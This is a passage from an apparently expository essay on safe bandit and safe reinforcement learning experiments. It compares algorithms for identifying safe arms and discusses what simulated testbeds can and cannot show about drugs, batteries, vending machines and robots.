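| Method | Better arms are all unsafe | All arms are safe | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and Kandasamy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Check safety first | 0.58 | 3.13 | 4.00 |
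| Check performance first | 3.09 | 0.84 | 3.47 |
| TF-LUCB-C, all tests on each pull | 1.77 | 1.98 | 2.78 |
| Racing, all tests on every remaining arm | 1.81 | 4.75 | 4.06 |

Algorithms waste tests on safe but poor arms if they check safety first, and on comparing obviously unsafe arms if they check performance first. *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback* (2025) reports a large improvement over checking safety first, in a problem where the answer is a set of arms that trade off several objectives.

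On the first problem, Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm needed about 70% more tests than checking safety first. They describe it as only slightly worse than the best method on the first two problems, which is fair only for the second. The algorithm never does very badly, which is an advantage when nobody knows in advance what kind of problem they face.

Most of the unavoidable work in the mixed problem is proving that the best arm is safe. This accounts for 225 of the total H of about 280, because two of that arm's three safety means are only 0.1 below the threshold.

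They also used the arthritis data with a second limit, so that the infection rate had to be below 25% and the rate of any adverse event below 50%. This changes the right answer from 75 mg to 150 mg, because 61.2% of patients on 75 mg had an adverse event. The placebo also fails, at 58%, so the second limit seems to reflect how often people in the trial fell ill more than the effects of the drug.

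Their algorithm again needed the fewest tests, but the totals don't translate into numbers of patients because the simulated noise had a variance of 1, at least four times that of a yes-or-no outcome. Separate tests also don't suit a clinical trial well, because a patient who takes 300 mg is exposed to all the side effects of that dose, whichever one the doctor records.

Every method found the right arm in every run. But each setting had only ten runs, so the true error rate in any one setting could still be as high as 26%.

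### When the exact answer is unstable

In *Safely Optimal*, Das, Azize and Basu (2026) show that identifying the exact best safe mixture is statistically unstable. They instead aim to find a safe mixture whose mean reward is within ε of the best.

The six-arm testbed has this problem at a threshold of 0.20, which is exactly A's mean cost. Any overestimate of that cost rules A out, and no number of pulls can prove that A is safe, so a learner that must give the exact answer never stops.

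Allowing mixtures makes a reward tolerance ε useful. If ε is 0.03, the learner can name a mixture of 90% A and 10% F, which has a mean reward of 0.57 and a mean cost of 0.185, 0.015 below the threshold. If the learner already knows F's cost, it can confirm that the mixture is safe with about 2,500 pulls of A. If ε is 0.01, the margin is only 0.005 and the learner needs about 25,000 pulls.

Das, Azize and Basu derive lower bounds for this relaxed goal, allowing an arm's rewards and costs to be correlated. Their method, PRUNE, puts the estimated rewards and costs into these bounds to decide which arm to sample, and uses two new stopping rules. They prove PRUNE is asymptotically optimal, meaning it needs close to the fewest possible samples when δ is very small.

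A small reward tolerance doesn't help if the answer has to be a single arm, because F is the only arm the learner can prove safe at a threshold of 0.20, and its mean reward is 0.30 below A's. The designer would have to tolerate some excess cost instead. According to *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022), pure-exploration methods for safe bandits typically look for arms that are nearly safe as well as nearly optimal. With a cost tolerance of 0.05, about 300 pulls are enough to accept A, but the answer key would then also have to count an arm with a mean cost of 0.25 as correct.

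## What a result says about learning outside the testbed

A testbed result applies directly only to simulated arms whose numbers the designer chose. How well it supports the designer's claims about patients or machines depends on how strong those claims are and how many of the testbed's assumptions hold in the real setting.

### Four claims, from weakest to strongest

The weakest claim a result can support is that the code works. In the six-arm testbed, always pulling A should cause harm about 2,000 times, and in 95% of runs the count should fall between 1,920 and 2,080. A count of 2,300 would almost certainly mean a bug.

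It takes more to show that a theorem's predicted pattern appears in the data. The theorem can be proved without a simulation, but theorems often describe very long runs, and a simulation can show whether the pattern is visible in a run of practical length. The formula for Chen and colleagues' doubly optimistic learner predicts about 180 pulls of E in 10,000 rounds, 215 in 100,000 and 250 in a million. If the count instead grew in proportion to the length of the run, either the code would be wrong or the designer would have misread the theorem.

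A designer can also use a single instance to show that a method doesn't always work, as long as the instance meets the method's own assumptions. Chen and colleagues found one such instance for Thompson sampling applied to safety by setting the best safe arm's mean cost exactly at the threshold. Their example doesn't show how often such instances occur in practice.

A testbed result can at most show that one method beats another across a stated family of instances. The usual 95% bound then applies to instances instead of runs, so a method that wins on all ten sampled instances could still lose on up to 26% of the family. Winning on more instances would not show that the method will do better in a hospital, because the hospital's problem was not drawn from the template.

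### What breaks when an assumption fails

The six-arm testbed lists every option in advance. If the arms were drugs and doctors could also prescribe them in pairs, there would be 21 options. Even if all 21 were as safe as A, showing that would take about 3,000 patients. The testbed has no cost distribution for an unlisted option, so it can't measure the harm that option does. An AI agent that writes and runs its own commands has no fixed list of actions.

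The learner also receives each cost as soon as it pulls an arm, whereas a side effect may take months to appear. If costs arrive 500 rounds late, every arm could be safe as far as the early data show, so the doubly optimistic learner pursues the highest reward. It pulls E about 360 times before it receives any cost, twice as many times as in an entire ordinary run.

A wrong threshold makes the safety score misleading. If the highest acceptable rate of harm were 0.15 instead of 0.30, F would be the only safe arm, and a learner that always pulled A would have made 10,000 unsafe plays and still received a perfect safety score. Leaving out a kind of harm has a similar effect. In the arthritis data, adding a second kind of harm changed the right dose from 75 mg to 150 mg.

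Adding up regret and violations assumes that the run continues after a mistake. Suppose instead that each harmful outcome has a 1 in 500 chance of ending the run. A learner that always pulls A would then last about 2,450 rounds on average and earn about 1,470, while one that always pulls F, the fallback, would last about 6,320 rounds and earn about 1,900. F becomes the better arm, although A earns twice as much per round. Exploration also becomes more dangerous, since the doubly optimistic learner gets about 90 harmful outcomes from E, which together have a 16% chance of ending the run.

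The testbed's distributions never change, either. If A's mean cost doubled to 0.40 after 5,000 pulls, a learner that averages all its data would need another 5,000 pulls before A's average reached the threshold of 0.30. A learner that averages only the last 200 pulls would need about 100. But it would also discard its evidence that E is unsafe, so it would have to keep testing E.

Finally, pulling an arm in the testbed has no effect on later rounds. This is reasonable when each round treats a new patient, but not when each round gives the same patient another dose, because many drugs build up in the body. Suppose A's mean cost rises by 0.01 with each consecutive pull and returns to 0.20 after a break. A becomes unsafe on the twelfth consecutive pull, and the best plan is to pull B once after every eleven pulls of A. A learner that looks for a single best arm can't find this schedule.

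### A testbed fitted to battery data

Fitting a testbed to real data seems like a way to avoid some of these problems. Dragazis and Pacchiano tried this in their battery test, which uses NASA's records of ageing lithium-ion batteries and treats the current as the dose and the temperature as the cost. For each decision, they used a language model to turn the records of the previous five time steps into 2,048 numbers describing the battery's condition.

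The records show outcomes only for the current each battery received, so a learner that chooses the current needs a model to supply the outcomes at other currents. Dragazis and Pacchiano fitted a linear model to about half the data, roughly 100,000 samples, and treated it as the truth when they ran their algorithm on the rest.

Dragazis and Pacchiano's algorithm assumes that the truth is linear. The batteries' recorded conditions are real, but the answer key comes from a fitted linear model, so the assumption holds by construction. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if real batteries behaved differently from the model. Dragazis and Pacchiano also compared the algorithm with a variant that sometimes plays a safe starting dose instead, but both use the same linear model, so the comparison can't expose a problem with it. The battery charts show only regret, not how often the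 temperature exceeded the limit.

A wrong model can be dangerous even when the data are accurate. Suppose harm rises with the square of the dose, but the learner models it as proportional to the dose. If a full dose has a mean harm of 1, a dose of 0.2 has a mean harm of 0.04. With enough data at that dose, the learner would predict a harm of 0.2 at full dose. That is within a threshold of 0.30, so the learner would give the next patient a full dose and cause, on average, five times the predicted harm.

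A designer could test for this by generating outcomes from a curved model while the learner keeps its linear one. The designer could also check the fitted model against the other half of the records and report how often a battery overheated when the model predicted it wouldn't.

The experiment does show that the algorithm can run with 2,048 inputs, taking about 30 minutes on a graphics processor. This supports the claim that the code works on a larger problem than those in the synthetic tests. Dragazis and Pacchiano leave a thorough study in clinical settings to future work.

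### When the simulator is out of date

A fitted model can also become wrong after starting out accurate. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, studied this problem with a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines. Each day, an operator picks one of six order quantities for each machine, starting with the policy that works best in a simulator of past demand. Over 1,024 days, demand shifts at some or all of the machines. Half of the shift takes about two days in the fastest case and about 230 days in the slowest.

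A fall in demand shows up as unsold stock, but a rise can go unnoticed, because when a machine sells out, we learn only that customers wanted at least as much as it held.

Parikh and colleagues compared four responses. The operator can keep the old policy, recalibrate the simulator using sales under the current policy, explore across all machines with UCB or Thompson sampling, or run randomised tests on a sample of machines, with a budget for the loss that the simulator predicts.

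There is a proof that no strategy can beat the old policy while the simulator is still correct. A testbed in which the learner starts with a correct model will therefore always make exploration look like a waste.

They also give an example with two actions in which no amount of recalibrating helps. The old policy always takes the first action, whose reward stays the same, while the second action's reward rises every round the operator doesn't take it. Suppose the second action starts 0.1 behind and gains 0.001 per round. It catches up after 100 rounds, but the operator can't see this in the data. Over 1,100 rounds, switching at the best moment would earn about 250 more than never switching. Over 2,100 rounds, the difference is about 1,000, so roughly doubling the length of the run quadruples the loss.

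In the simulations, the best response depended on the price of a mistake. When unsold stock was cheap, no strategy beat the old policy by more than about 3%. When it was expensive and a hidden rise in demand affected many machines, Parikh and colleagues found much larger gains:

| Strategy | Median gain over the old policy |
|---|---|
| Randomised tests | 72% |
| Recalibration | 51% |
| Thompson sampling | 50% |
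| UCB | 35% |

UCB and Thompson sampling explored on every machine, which was very expensive when demand hadn't changed and mistakes were costly. UCB finished 16% to 30% below the old policy, and Thompson sampling finished 87% to 96% below it. The randomised tests usually cost only about 2% compared with recalibration.

The exact ranking is less certain. Parikh and colleagues tuned their testing strategy on nine of the 25 scenarios in each family and then scored it on all 25. They chose UCB's settings using only a family where mistakes did little harm, which may have put it at a disadvantage where mistakes did more. In the family where the randomised tests gained most, picking the tests at random worked about as well as ranking them with the simulator. Parikh and colleagues used no real data and acknowledge that the results could differ in other systems.

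The budget limits only the loss that the simulator predicts. The real loss can exceed this by an amount that grows with the simulator's error, so the budget gives the least protection when the simulator is most out of date.

An operator can't avoid the problem by waiting for evidence either. Parikh and colleagues prove that detecting a hidden change requires trying the action that the policy avoids, and that doing so worsens performance if nothing has changed. In the six-arm testbed, pulling E 57 times every 1,000 rounds to check whether it has become safe would add 570 unsafe plays to a run, about three times the doubly optimistic learner's total.

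### When costs change arbitrarily

Demand at vending machines shifts gradually. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) considers a harder problem, in which costs and rewards can change from round to round as if an opponent chose them.

Suppose E's mean cost in the six-arm testbed is 0.50 for the first 5,000 rounds and zero afterwards. Its average over the run is 0.25, so in hindsight a learner could have pulled E every time and kept its average cost within the threshold. A learner that follows the mixture rule in every round can give E only a third of its pulls in the first half, and it earns 667 less than one that always pulls E. The learner that always pulls E has an uncredited excess cost of 1,000. Both losses grow in proportion to the length of the run. Stradi and colleagues credit Mannor and colleagues (2009) with proving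 that no algorithm can guarantee slower growth for both when the limits change arbitrarily.

They therefore look for guarantees that weaken gradually as the costs change more. Their measure of change, C, adds up the differences between the actual mean costs and the closest set of fixed ones over all arms and rounds. If arm A's mean cost were 0.40 instead of 0.20 in 50 rounds and nothing else changed, C would be 10.

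If the learner sees what every arm would have given, regret and uncredited excess both grow roughly like √T + C, where T is the number of rounds. In a true bandit, the learner sees only the result of the arm it pulled. The guarantee for excess is then about the same, but the regret guarantee becomes √T + C√T. For 10,000 rounds and a C of 10, that is 1,100 instead of 110, ignoring constants. The regret guarantee is weaker because an error in an arm's estimated cost shrinks only as the learner pulls that arm again.

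To limit such errors, their bandit algorithm first pulls every arm √T times. In the six-arm testbed, this means pulling E 100 times before trying to avoid it. The algorithm then chooses among mixtures that could still be safe.

The guarantee requires one arm to stay strictly safe in every round. F could be that arm only if its mean cost always stayed below 0.30. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a contaminated batch that makes every treatment dangerous at once.

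Stradi and colleagues give proofs rather than simulations, and the constants in their bounds are large. With their error parameter at 1%, the regret bound for the six-arm testbed is about 6,600 even if the costs never change, which is more than five times what random play would lose against the best mixture. They suspect that some extra regret is unavoidable in the bandit case but have not proved it. Simulating changes in A's cost that last 50, 100 and 200 rounds would show whether regret rises as steeply as the formula allows.

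### When one choice affects the next

A bandit learner that makes a mistake faces the same arms in the next round, but a rover that drives into a crater may never get out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) released GP-Safety-Gym, a test environment for problems like the rover's. GP stands for Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at unvisited places from those nearby.

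The learner moves between states, such as positions on a map. Each state has a reward and a safety value, both unknown at first, and the learner must never enter a state whose safety value is below a threshold. Wachi and Sui assume that the learner starts in a state known to be safe and that safety changes gradually between nearby states.

Suppose the safety value is at least 0.8 where the rover stands, the threshold is 0.5, and the value can fall by at most 0.1 per metre. Every position within three metres is then safe, but the rover may go to one only if it can also return to ground it already knows to be safe without crossing anything that might be unsafe. Unlike a bandit problem, this setting can contain traps, such as a flat crater floor that is harmless in itself but has no known safe way out.

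Wachi and Sui's algorithm first expands the region it can show to be safe, then looks for reward inside it. They tested it in GP-Safety-Gym and in a simulation of Mars exploration that used real terrain data.

More recent work avoids a separate stage for mapping out what is safe. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, argue that such a stage wastes exploration and allows arbitrarily poor performance until it ends. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or old data. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and following the cautious policy from then on. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over.

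For example, ignoring the discount on later costs, if the budget is 25 and the cost so far is 15, SOOPER would allow an action with an estimated future cost of 8 but not one with 12. SOOPER also trains in a learned model of the environment, where an attempt ends when the cautious policy would have to step in. The learner then receives only that policy's expected reward, so it earns more by finding better routes that don't require the policy to step in.

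The cautious policy plays the same role as the fallback arm, F, but has to meet a much stronger condition. F only has to be safe when the learner pulls it. Wendl and colleagues assume that, from every state, their cautious policy's expected future cost is no higher than the best safe policy's. This includes difficult states that the learner's own actions have led to. They also assume that the learned model's error margins are reliable.

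SOOPER was tested on five simulated tasks, with cautious policies trained under the wrong dynamics. It stayed within the cost limit throughout learning on every task, and performed at least as well as any other method that did so. It was then trained on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. There it earned roughly twice as much reward as the cautious policy and met the safety constraint throughout.

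This is better evidence about the real world than any bandit testbed can provide, because the car had delays in its controls and measurements that no designer had put there. But five training runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 45%. The limit also applies to the expected cost of a whole attempt, not to each moment. Wendl and colleagues list limits on particular states and learning without resets as problems still to solve. The second matters because an aircraft or a patient can't go back to the start after a bad attempt.

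### Why a simple test is still worth running

The best argument for a simple testbed is that if a method fails when its assumptions hold, there is little reason to trust it when they don't. The tests also run quickly. Dragazis and Pacchiano report that their synthetic tests took under two minutes in total on a laptop.

This defence works only if the test meets the method's assumptions. Safe-LUCB would be useless in the six-arm testbed because the arms there are unrelated, but that is no reason to reject it for choosing among doses of a single drug. Thompson sampling's failure at the threshold is more serious, because the costs there fitted its model exactly.

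How strongly a pass suggests that a method will work outside the testbed depends on how many bad methods also pass. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidate methods would work in practice, that 95% of those pass the testbed, and that 60% of the others pass too. Failing lowers the chance that a method works from 50% to 11%, but passing raises it only to 61%. If the designer added harder cases that only 20% of the bad methods could pass, and the good ones did as well as before, a pass would raise it to 83%. The designer could easily add costs that arrive late, or a safe arm that becomes unsafe halfway through the run.
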